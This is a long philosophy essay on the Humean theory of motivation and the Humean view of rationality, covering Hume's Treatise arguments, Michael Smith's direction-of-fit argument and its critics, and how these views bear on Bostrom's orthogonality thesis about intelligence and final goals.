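# Humean theories of motivation, irrational basic preferences and the orthogonality thesis

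## Three claims about reason, desire and intelligence

Two views about reason and desire are named after David Hume. The Humean theory of motivation is that belief alone never moves anyone to act; action always takes a desire as well. The Humean view of rationality is that a desire someone has for its own sake is never irrational in itself, and that only false beliefs, bad choices of means or inconsistency are open to criticism. Philosophers still disagree about both. The two views bear on the orthogonality thesis, a more recent claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate goal. Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about artificial agents. The thesis might be false if good enough reasoning could give a mind new goals or show that its old ones were irrational.

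### Belief and desire

A woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella to work. Asked why, she would probably mention the clouds. A fuller answer is that she believes it will rain, believes the umbrella will keep her dry, and wants to stay dry. Her neighbour sees the same clouds and has the same beliefs, but he leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys walking in the rain and doesn't want to stay dry.

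A belief represents the world as being some way, and it should change when the evidence does. Desire, in the broad sense philosophers use here, covers any state of wanting, preferring, caring or being averse that disposes someone to act, whether or not it feels like a craving. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, counts aversions as desires too, such as the wish not to miss a flight, which brings anxiety when things go badly and relief when they go well. According to the most widely accepted theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, or to things appearing good.

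If "desire" meant only "whatever state moves a person to act", the Humean theory would be empty, because it would be true by definition that action requires a desire. To avoid this, Sinhababu holds that a desire also directs attention and brings pleasure or displeasure. If people did not have those experiences when they act, that would count against his theory.

Philosophers often describe the difference between belief and desire in terms of "direction of fit". Beliefs should match the world, so someone who believes it will rain should drop that belief if the sky clears. Desires dispose people to make the world match them, so someone who wants to be dry and is getting wet opens an umbrella. Philosophers commonly compare beliefs to statements and desires to commands, but they don't agree on what the comparison means when taken literally.

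### Means and basic preferences

The woman wants the umbrella in order to stay dry, and she wants to stay dry because wet clothes are uncomfortable. If asked why she minds discomfort, she may have no further reason to give. In that case, avoiding discomfort is a basic preference of hers, meaning one she has for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Philosophers also call this an intrinsic desire, and Bostrom calls an artificial agent's version a final goal.

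One way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when her beliefs change. If she learns that the umbrella leaks, she will stop wanting to carry it, but she will dislike discomfort as much as before. A single desire can also be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Some desires depend on a deeper one without being a means to it. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to yell at a drunk outside the window, and keeping quiet is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it.

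Reasoning can change desires of these dependent kinds, and nobody finds this very mysterious. It is much less clear whether reasoning can create a basic preference or show that one is mistaken.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

The word "reason" has two relevant senses. A motivating reason explains why someone acted, while a normative reason counts in favour of acting, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and if she acts because of that fact, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, which would be her motivating reason but not a normative reason for the tax.

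Either kind of reason can also occur without the other. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, imagines jumping into a canal because of a belief that seemed to give him a reason to jump but did not. He has a motivating reason but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him.

A side dispute concerns what motivating reasons are. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, takes them to be psychological states, each a pair of a desire and a belief about means. Many philosophers now disagree, because people deciding what to do think mostly about the world and not about their own minds. Othello thinks about what Desdemona has supposedly done, and hardly at all about his believing it. Smith replies that both descriptions can be right, because the consideration is in the foreground of the person's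 thinking while the desire and the belief work in the background and cause the action. His usage suits the debate about Humean motivation, which is mostly about those background causes.

### The Humean theory of motivation

The Humean theory of motivation is about what causes action. David Lewis, one of its best-known defenders, put it this way in *Desire as belief* (1988): "we are disposed to do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs." Without any desires, he added, we would never be moved more to do one thing than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* illustrates the idea with a medical case. Someone can believe that an antibiotic cures a certain infection and not be moved at all. She takes it if she also thinks she has the infection and wants to be cured. (Or, the entry allows, if she judges that she ought to treat it, and whether that judgment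 could do the work without a desire is what Humeans and their opponents disagree about.)

The Humean theory of motivation has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version holds that people never act without a desire. Some rationalists accept this, as the PhilPapers summary of the debate points out, but still think that a belief can produce a new desire without the help of an existing one. Suppose a man comes to believe that he is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam, and the belief makes him want to give it, although he had no earlier desire to do what morality requires. He then gives the money. This is consistent with the weaker version, because he wanted to give the money before he gave it, but the stronger version rules it out. Sinhababu defends the stronger version with two propositions. The first is that action requires a desire, and that a desire and a belief about means are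 enough to produce it. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its starting points.

Humeans also disagree about which agents the theory applies to. Some regard it as a truth about the concept of action, which would make it hold for every possible agent. Sinhababu claims it only for human beings and thinks agents with a different psychology are possible.

### The Humean view of rationality

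The Humean view of rationality concerns when we can criticise someone as irrational. In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell summarises Hume's classic position as the view that our desires settle our ends and reason only identifies the means to them. So a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella can be irrational in a few ways. She might believe that it will rain when all the evidence is against it. She might try to keep dry with a paper hat. Or her preferences might be inconsistent, so that she prefers walking to the bus, the bus to a taxi, and a taxi to walking. But if she simply likes being soaked, on the Humean view she is unusual but not irrational.

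The two Humean views are easy to confuse, since the same people often hold both. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home because he wants to be cold and miserable. He wants misery for its own sake, not because he thinks he deserves it or that any good will come of it. Two of his friends agree that he acted because of this desire, and that he would not have acted at all without some desire. One thinks his tastes are odd but not mistaken. The other thinks the desire itself is irrational, because there is nothing desirable about misery. Both friends accept the Humean theory of motivation, but only the first accepts the Humean view of rationality.

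Smith holds something like the second friend's position. He accepts Hume's account of what moves people but thinks some intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism, for instance when they are not suitably general or do not form a coherent and unified set with the person's other desires. (He means "reasoned criticism" to be broader than the everyday charge of irrationality.) He has since given up part of the case he made for this in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but he still accepts the conclusion and now defends it in another way.

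Conversely, someone could reject the Humean theory of motivation and still deny that basic preferences can be irrational. They could think that, as a fact about human psychology, a moral belief sometimes motivates people without a desire, and also that a person who is unmoved by the belief and wants something else entirely is not irrational.

In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu discusses the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection to combining the Humean theories of action and rationality. Suppose people always do whatever maximises expected desire-satisfaction, meaning the satisfaction each option would bring, weighted by how likely they think it is. If doing this is also rational, then everybody always acts rationally, which is hard to believe. Sinhababu replies that a desire's force at a given moment can differ from its strength over time. A person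 who cares more about her health than about dessert may still eat the pie in front of her, because seeing it gives her desire for dessert more force than its usual strength would warrant. She does what moves her most, but acts irrationally by the standard of her own desires.

Another claim often called Humean is that all normative reasons depend on desires. On this view, a person has a reason to drink hot chocolate only because she wants something that drinking it would give her. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish this claim from the Humean theory of motivation, which concerns only motivating reasons. Someone can believe that desire motivates every act and still think that a man standing on another person's foot has a reason to get off it, whatever he wants.

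### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" and claims that agents can vary freely along both, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Bostrom claims that nearly every point on this graph represents a possible agent. There could be a brilliant agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or one that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible.

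The "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to store complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are equally likely or that designers could easily give an intelligent machine whatever goal they had in mind.

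Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The woman shows this skill when she reads the clouds correctly and remembers the umbrella, whether or not staying dry is worth wanting. He avoids the word "rationality" in the thesis itself because some philosophers use it to mean more than this skill, including a sensitivity to what there is reason to want.

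The worry is roughly that if some things really are good, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover this, much as it would discover facts about chemistry. If it is also true that nobody can believe a thing to be good without coming to want it, that mind would want what is good, and the brilliant paperclip maximiser would be impossible. The Humean theory of motivation would rule out this second assumption. Bostrom cites Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as recent defenders of the theory, and adds that his thesis can draw support from it without presupposing it.

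Whether the worry applies depends on which version of the theory he has in mind. The weaker version allows a belief about the good to produce a new desire, which is enough to raise the worry. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith proposed that a person who believes she would want something if she were rational will tend to start wanting it for its own sake. The stronger version rules this out, but Sinhababu, who defends it, does so only for human beings.

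Bostrom discusses the Humean view of rationality through Derek Parfit's argument that certain basic preferences would be irrational, such as that of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. He claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since someone with this preference could still be extremely good at planning. So even if Parfit is right, a very intelligent mind could have such preferences.

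## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot move us

Both Humean views go back to a few pages of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume has already argued that human actions have causes as regular as those of physical events, and he now asks what those causes are. He complains that philosophers usually describe a combat between reason and passion (his word for emotions and desires of every kind) and tell people to side with reason. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion.

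### From reasoning to action

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration concerns abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics. Probable reasoning draws on experience, and in deciding how to act we use it to learn what causes what.

Mathematics on its own doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The arithmetic influences his actions only through his belief about what effect paying that sum will have. If he didn't care about the debt or anything that depended on it, he could calculate the sum correctly and still not pay.

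That leaves reasoning about causes. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, we feel averse to it or drawn to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think will cause or prevent it. The woman who dislikes being wet comes to want an umbrella once she realizes it will keep the rain off. Her reasoning has changed what she does, but in Hume's words "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If she didn't mind getting wet, learning what umbrellas do would not make her want one.

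Hume then argues that reason can't stop an action either. Suppose an angry man is about to hit someone and something holds him back. Hume thinks that only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, and that whatever supplied the contrary impulse could have moved the man by itself if he hadn't been angry. Since reason supplies no impulses, another passion must be restraining him, perhaps fear or kindness. Here Hume writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

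The Hume scholar Elizabeth Radcliffe stresses in *Hume, Passion, and Action* (2018) that Hume was not the first to claim that reason needs help to move anyone. Descartes, Locke and Spinoza had held this, and so had committed rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees Hume's originality in the further claim that reason also needs the help of our inclinations to control a passion. Many of Hume's contemporaries would have resisted that claim, since they wanted reason to govern the passions even if it couldn't act alone.

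### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume has a separate argument that doesn't mention impulses. A belief conflicts with the truth when it fails to match what it represents, but Hume claims that a passion represents nothing. It is an "original existence", a state that a person is in. A man's anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than his being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall does. Hume thinks it makes as little sense to call his anger false as to call his height false. Since reason deals in truth and falsity, it cannot contradict a passion.

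According to Radcliffe's book, most of the thinkers Hume was answering held that passions represent things as good or evil, and so can be false. On such a view, a miser's greed represents money as better than it is, and reason can correct the greed like any other error. If passions represent nothing, reason has no error of this kind to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that Hume later extends the point to actions, which in his strict sense are neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

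### The fruit and the scratched finger

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases. In the first, the passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, such as a child's fear of a monster under the bed. In the second, a person is wrong about causes and effects and so chooses means that won't achieve the end. Hume may want a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, "but whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". The longing ends because the belief it depended on is gone, not because reason opposed it. Hume adds that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion.

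Hume holds that no other passion can be contrary to reason, and he gives extreme examples. He writes that he could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason, and that he could equally choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Hume means that someone could have either preference without believing anything false, and that in such a case the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" it. He isn't recommending these preferences, but reason doesn't support the opposite ones either. We can still find a man monstrous for preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and Hume's own moral theory allows for this because it explains moral judgment through feelings of approval and disapproval. One of his examples is absurdly selfish and the other absurdly self-sacrificing, so reason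 favours neither a person's own interests nor other people's.

His remaining example concerns prudence. He says it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". "Acknowledg'd" means that the person knows the other option would be better for him, so his preference does not rest on a factual mistake. A trivial pleasure can produce a stronger desire than a great one, and Hume finds this no more mysterious than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds when it is in the right position.

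Here Hume goes further than many modern Humeans. Sinhababu considers the woman irrational for eating the pie when she cares more about her health. Hume would call her imprudent, but he has no grounds for calling her action contrary to reason. His two cases also leave out inconsistent preferences, which the modern Humean view of rationality usually counts as a fault.

### Calm passions

Hume argues that some passions are so calm that we mistake them for reason. He uses this to explain why people often seem to overcome a passion by thinking clearly, although he denies that reason can oppose passion. His examples are benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. People who judge by how things feel confuse these passions with reasoning, because neither usually involves noticeable emotion. On his view, what we call strength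 of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones.

A calm passion can be strong. Once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", Hume says, it can direct a person's conduct without any agitation, because nothing is left to resist it. The same good can produce a violent passion when it is close and a calm one when it is far off. *Hume's Theory of Motivation* gives the example of a parent who sets money aside for the children's education while planning the family budget. The parent notices only a thought about how much to save each month if the children are to get through university. Hume would say that a calm kindness to children also motivates the parent.

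This explains a lot of ordinary behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the theory. Hume concedes that calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", and a rationalist can attribute the same effects to the parent's judgment alone about what the children need. The calm passions show that Hume's theory can accommodate cool, deliberate action, but to show that the theory is true, he has to rely on his two arguments.

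### Problems with the arguments

The argument about motives assumes that Hume's list of the kinds of reasoning is complete. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects that this assumption begs the question. Someone who believes in practical reasoning, which ends in a decision or an intention, would say that Hume has left out a third kind. The reply that reason only discovers truth and falsehood assumes what needed to be proved.

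*Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (Mason 2005) sets out a related objection from Korsgaard. She distinguishes doubts about whether reason can move us from doubts about which principles reason contains. If reason did include a substantive principle of conduct, as Kant thought, a rational person might act on it simply because it is a principle of reason. Hume can rule this out only if he has already shown that there is no such principle, and he hasn't. Korsgaard seems right that Hume's argument isn't a proof. It still works as a challenge, because anyone who believes in the extra kind of reasoning has to describe it and explain how it could move someone who doesn't already care about its conclusions.

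Hume's own view of causation raises a further difficulty. He thinks we learn what causes what only from experience, and that before we look, "any thing may produce any thing". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is then hard to see how he could show that a belief cannot possibly cause a passion. At most he can say that, as far as anyone has observed, beliefs don't do this on their own, and one clear counterexample would refute him.

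In the argument from representation, Hume claims that passions don't represent anything, meaning that they aren't copies of how things are. Passions can still be about things, as anger is usually anger at somebody and a desire to stay dry is about staying dry. Radcliffe's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with her that Hume neither overlooked nor denied this. But the woman's desire to stay dry isn't a copy of her being dry, and it doesn't become false when she gets soaked. Modern Humeans make a similar point by saying that desires have a different direction of fit from beliefs.

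Read this way, the argument gives a good reason to think that desires can't be false, but it doesn't show that they can't be wrong in some other way. Suppose a man is terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless. All his beliefs about the spider are true, yet his fear seems to be a mistaken response to it. Hume would have to say that the fear is merely unusual or inconvenient. Millgram asks why a mental state couldn't both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions appear to do, and Hume's argument contains no answer.

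Millgram offers an explanation of why Hume saw no need to defend the premise. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them, and he distinguished kinds of representing state by how vivid the picture was. A faint picture of a golden mountain is a fancy, and a more vivid one is a belief. A desire for a golden mountain doesn't fit anywhere on this scale, since extra evidence makes a belief more vivid without turning it into a desire. So Hume had to conclude that desires aren't pictures at all. Few philosophers now accept this theory of how thoughts get their content, and without it the premise needs a new defence.

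### Whether Hume held the modern Humean views

Scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted either of the views named after him. On the traditional reading, reason produces beliefs, so if reason can't move us, beliefs can't either, and every action needs a desire. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, argues that this reading conflates reason with belief. Hume says only that reason alone can't move us, and many beliefs don't come from reason alone. Earlier in the *Treatise*, where he discusses the influence of belief, he writes that belief gives an idea "a like influence on the passions" to that of an impression. If we believe a pain is coming, the thought of it affects us much as a present pain does, but less strongly.

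Sandis applies the same distinction to morality. Hume argues that moral opinions move people, that conclusions of reason alone do not, and therefore that moral opinions are not conclusions of reason alone. Many readers have inferred that moral opinions aren't beliefs at all. On Sandis's reading, they can be beliefs that come partly from feeling, and they can move people by themselves. This puts Hume closest to a moderate anti-Humean about motivation, who thinks belief can sometimes motivate by itself.

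Radcliffe defends the traditional reading. In the William & Mary interview *Passion versus reason*, she describes opponents who think that believing it is raining could make someone take an umbrella even without a desire to stay dry, and she denies that Hume agreed with them. Hume's passages about expected pleasure and pain are the main evidence against her. Qu and Radcliffe, in *David Hume*, reply that the prospect of pleasure can give rise to a motive without the belief supplying the force, and that for Hume belief influences behaviour only where passions are already present.

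The passages fit the weaker version of the Humean theory of motivation well, because the belief that pleasure is coming produces a desire, which leads to action. They are harder to reconcile with the stronger version, because Hume mentions no earlier desire from which the new one comes. To find the stronger version in Hume, we have to suppose that a standing inclination towards pleasure is always involved. He may have thought so, but he doesn't say it explicitly.

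There is sharper disagreement about the Humean view of rationality. Most people who call themselves Humeans think that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. On Millgram's reading, Hume denied even this. Suppose you want a persimmon, you know there is one on top of the refrigerator, and nothing else competes for your attention, but you feel no inclination to fetch it. Millgram's Hume would not call this irrational. He thinks most of us are built so that our desires follow our beliefs about means, which is useful, but someone built differently makes no mistake. On this reading, the woman who tries to keep dry with a paper hat can be criticized for believing that it will work, but she is not irrational if she knows it won't and wears it anyway while still wanting to stay dry.

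Millgram's main evidence is that both of Hume's arguments, if they work, exclude all practical reasoning, including reasoning about means. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, defends the more familiar reading, on which Hume does have a theory of reasoning about means. She imagines someone who feels that cruelty is vicious, works out that boasting to a friend would be cruel, and concludes that she ought not to boast. For Radcliffe this is practical reasoning because it can lead to action. Mason observes, however, that on this account someone who reasons this way and boasts anyway is less than virtuous but not irrational. So Radcliffe's Hume and Millgram's Hume have similar views of the persimmon case.

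Hume never says explicitly whether ignoring a known means to one's end is contrary to reason, and his later books don't settle it. His 1757 *Dissertation on the Passions* leaves out both arguments, according to Qu and Radcliffe. Millgram notes that Hume had by then withdrawn his claim that ideas of the same thing differ only in vividness, and thinks this is why the arguments disappeared. He concludes that modern Humeans can't simply borrow them. *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998) suggests that the arguments might be rebuilt from assumptions about reason that modern Humeans do accept. They would then count against the one requirement of reason that most Humeans want to keep, that we take the means to our ends.

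## The modern case that action needs a desire

Hume's own arguments rest on a theory of thought that few philosophers still accept, so modern Humeans have needed new ones. Smith (1987) gives the most influential in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, arguing that having a motivating reason always consists partly in having a desire.

### Smith's argument

Smith wants to establish P1, the claim that a person has a motivating reason to do A if and only if there is some B such that she wants to do B and believes that she would do B if she did A. For the woman in the rain, A is taking the umbrella and B is staying dry. P1 also requires the desire and the belief to be "appropriately related", which Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains as the person putting the two together in her mind. If a man wants to find his sister a present and believes that the corner shop sells scarves,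 but never connects the two, then under P1 they don't give him a motivating reason to go into the shop.

The argument has four steps.

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal. Smith takes this to be a commonplace. If carrying the umbrella served no aim of the woman's at all, we would put it down to habit or absent-mindedness.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit. If she is aiming to stay dry and is getting wet, her goal isn't mistaken. It is the getting wet that has to change.
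3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason involves desiring.

P1 also includes a belief, because a goal alone doesn't determine what to do. Someone who wants to stay dry but has no idea how to do it has no reason yet to pick up one object rather than another.

Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, explains that for Smith a desire is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, so people can act on a desire without feeling one. This lets Smith answer an example of G. F. Schueler's, in which a man trudges off to the last committee meeting of the year on a sunny Friday, telling himself that he has no desire whatsoever to go. The man is right in the everyday sense, but in Smith's sense he wants to go, since going will serve some goal he has.

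A person can also have a goal without wanting to bring about any further result. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a Durham University thesis, raises the objection that someone may keep a promise out of duty rather than for anything that keeping it will produce. This is a problem only if "goal" means a future state of affairs. Smith can let the goal be keeping the promise, and the thesis accepts that the first step is then hard to dispute.

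### Direction of fit

The argument depends on what it means to say that the world has to fit a mental state. The idea goes back to an example by Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the list and a belief is like the record.

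Mark Platts distinguished belief from desire by saying that a false belief should change, but an unfulfilled desire need not. Smith avoids the word "should". According to *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law 2007), this is because he later uses belief and desire to analyse judgements about what we should do, and the analysis would be circular if his accounts of belief and desire already relied on "should".

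Smith instead describes how beliefs and desires tend to behave. Let p be the claim that the woman is dry, and suppose she has a perception that not p, because she feels rain running down her neck. Given that perception, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes her to make p true. So she stops believing that she is dry but still wants to be, and opens the umbrella.

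This definition is meant to connect goals with desires. Smith (2004) argues in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, first published in 1988 as a reply to a critic, that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and so must be a disposition to bring the goal about. He takes a desire to be a disposition of that kind.

### Problems with the definition

Sobel and Copp's main objection concerns the word "perception". Smith is trying to say what beliefs and desires are, so he can't use the notion of belief in his definition. But saying that a driver perceives that the road is wet normally implies that she believes it is. Smith therefore speaks of "a perception with the content that not p", which also covers cases where the road merely looks wet.

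Then the definition gives the wrong results. On hot days a dry road often looks as if it has puddles on it, and an experienced driver who sees this has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. She would stop believing it only if she took the appearance to be accurate, which is itself a belief. The same problem arises if Smith speaks of a perception that she counts as evidence, since counting something as evidence is also a belief.

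Sobel and Copp add examples of beliefs that persist despite contrary appearances and a desire that doesn't. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would shake him. Both men have beliefs, not mere wishes. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she supports another team. Her desire that they win disappears when she sees that they aren't winning, much as a belief would, but it is a real desire while it lasts.

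Law has a more serious example of the same kind. Amartya Sen reported that women in India typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. His explanation was that the women knew they had less access to health care and had become content with less. On Law's reading, they stopped desiring good care because they saw that they would not get it.

Smith can be defended on the ground that he says only that beliefs tend to give way. Sugar is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Similarly, Fred's belief may have the usual tendency, and his stubbornness may be interfering with it. Law replies with a visual illusion. He draws two lines on the board, measures them to check that they are equal, and adds marks at the ends that make one look longer. He still believes they are equal, and there is no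 sign that anything is interfering with a tendency to change his mind. Smith seems to have no good answer to this case, or to the puddles.

Smith suggests a betting test for hard cases. A person who desires that p will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery whose prize is p. Sobel and Copp reply that this test can't detect some desires. For example, Sue wants the 49ers to win a real contest, and nobody can award that as a prize.

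Sobel and Copp still think beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including their roles in reasoning, and that a good account would use a variety of these differences. But Smith's third step treats any state with the right direction of fit as a desire. If being a desire takes more than that, someone might have a goal without a desire.

### Whether one state could be both

The argument also requires that no single state can have both directions of fit. Some anti-Humeans about motivation think that moral judgements have both. They call such states "besires", because they represent the world as beliefs do and also move people as desires do. Smith considers the idea incoherent because a besire that p would have to both disappear and endure in the presence of a perception that not p.

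Holton thinks this argument confuses two contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong would give up the belief if she became convinced that racism is not wrong. But the belief disposes her to make racism less common, not to make it wrong, and she can keep that disposition however much racism she sees. So the same state could disappear if she perceived that racism is not wrong, yet persist if she perceived that racism is common. Holton concludes that Smith is left with an argument from economy: we can explain everything people do with separate beliefs and desires, so we don't need besires. That is a reason to prefer the Humean theory if its explanations are as good as its rivals', but it doesn't show that the rivals are impossible.

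Going back to Platts's "should" doesn't restore the impossibility. Law imagines that someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and that you somehow manage it. You then have an evidential reason to drop the belief and a financial reason to keep it, and these don't contradict each other because they are of different sorts. A moral judgement could likewise be subject to evidence, as beliefs are, and to moral or practical considerations, as desires are.

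Critics have also objected that no single notion of direction of fit supports every step of Smith's argument. If "the world must fit this state" means that the world ought to fit it, the second step is doubtful, because many people have goals that the world ought not to fit. If it means only that the state endures and disposes the person to act, the second step is plausible. But then the belief that racism is wrong may be such a state, since it may dispose the woman to reduce racism. The third step would simply relabel that belief as a desire, which an anti-Humean has no reason to accept.

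Smith faces a similar problem with hopes, wishes and other motivating states, so he replaces "desire" with Donald Davidson's broader term "pro-attitude". Holton warns that the theory becomes empty if "pro-attitude" just means whatever gets a person to act. If it means something narrower, Smith has to show that every action comes from a state with those narrower features. Holton thinks intentions may be an exception, because they plausibly motivate us and we have a kind of control over them that we don't have over our desires.

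### What the argument leaves open

Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not identified the central issue between the two sides, and that his arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour. In his reply, Smith restated the argument and his claim that P1 defines the Humean theory.

P1 places no limit on where a desire comes from, so it is consistent with the Oxfam case, in which a man's belief about his obligations makes him want to give. If the belief produced his desire without help from anything he already wanted, then the belief is the source of his motivation, and Hume denied that reason could be such a source. Someone who thinks moral beliefs often work this way could still accept all four steps of Smith's argument.

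Sinhababu defends a stronger theory designed to exclude this possibility. Under its first proposition, the Desire-Belief Theory of Action, action requires a desire, as it does under P1. The proposition differs slightly from P1 in allowing action without any belief about means. If a man wants to move his hand and moves it, Sinhababu sees no need to insist that the man also relied on the belief that by moving his hand he would move his hand.

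Sinhababu's second proposition, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among the premises. The woman's wish for an umbrella meets this condition because she reasoned from her desire to stay dry. The man's wish to give to Oxfam doesn't meet it if his only premise was that he was obliged to give. On Sinhababu's theory, the man must already have wanted something, such as to do his duty or to help people in need. Without this restriction, Sinhababu writes, "reason can raise an army of new desires" to oppose the ones a person already has.

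Sinhababu expresses the consequence for beliefs in a formula:

For every x, Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx)

Bx means that x is a belief, Cx that x can cause action by itself, and Rx that x can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. According to the formula, no belief can cause action in either way. Smith's P1 rules out the first way but not the second.

The second proposition covers only reasoning, so a blow to the head, or growing up, could still give someone a desire that didn't come from an earlier one. The proposition also leaves open whether any desire is irrational. Ralph Wedgwood considered a version of the Humean theory on which all motivation ultimately comes from desires that reason does not require anyone to have. Sinhababu omits that last condition. He thinks that if reason turned out to require everyone to desire pleasure, or the good, it would be strange for the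 Humean theory to imply that this desire can't move anyone.

### What desires do

Sinhababu argues that we should accept the Humean theory because it gives a simpler explanation than its competitors of how people act, feel and deliberate. He doesn't argue from the concept of a reason. For the theory to succeed, then, desires must have effects we can look for besides the actions they are supposed to explain.

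The most obvious effect is motivation, which Sinhababu says increases with the strength of the desire and with how likely the person thinks it is that the action will satisfy it. Suppose, to make it simple, that we multiply the two. A woman wants to see a popular film with a strength of 10 but thinks she has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a ticket, which gives 3. She wants to see another film with a strength of only 4 but thinks her chance is 90 per cent, which gives 3.6. She will set off for the second film. (He says "set off" and not "succeed", in effect, because someone who doesn't know that he is paralysed can begin to act on a desire without being able to finish.)

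Desires also produce pleasure and displeasure. If the woman unexpectedly hears that tickets are left for the popular film, she will be pleased, roughly in proportion to how much she wanted to see it and how much her estimate of her chances has risen. Vividly imagining the film can please her too. Third, desires direct attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie, especially whatever makes it look delicious, and not the grain of the wooden table.

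Finally, vivid images of what a person wants temporarily strengthen the desire. Sinhababu takes this from Hume, who illustrates it with a story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greek ships in a nearby harbour. He explained it only to Aristides, who told the Athenians that it was very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. One historian thought this showed how much they loved justice. Hume disagreed, because the Athenians had heard only the general word "advantage", which is hard to picture. Sinhababu adds that if they had imagined burning enemy ships and raiding the coast, they might well have voted the other way.

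Vivid images don't always lead people to act on a desire. Seeing someone fall ill after eating a strange fruit, for example, puts others off it. Sinhababu replies that first seeing the fruit may have strengthened the desire for it, but the new belief that it is harmful outweighs this effect. The reply is reasonable, though it makes the claim that vivid images strengthen desire harder to test.

In his dissertation, Sinhababu holds that desire is necessarily connected with motivation and pleasure, while its effects on attention and the effects of vividness on it are contingent. This makes his theory easier to refute than Smith's. Holton describes Quinn's case of a man who compulsively turns on every radio he can find and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Smith could say that the man is disposed to turn radios on and therefore desires to. Sinhababu can say that the man has this desire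 only if he would feel some pleasure at the prospect of the radios being on, and in Quinn's case he feels none. The Humean can reply that compulsive behaviour isn't intentional action and so falls outside the theory, but Holton notes that this is controversial.

Other possible counterexamples involve ordinary deliberation. Stephen Darwall, for example, describes a person who seems to reason her way to a new motive without any earlier desire. Sinhababu argues that the feelings people have in such cases are evidence of an earlier desire.

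### How far each version reaches

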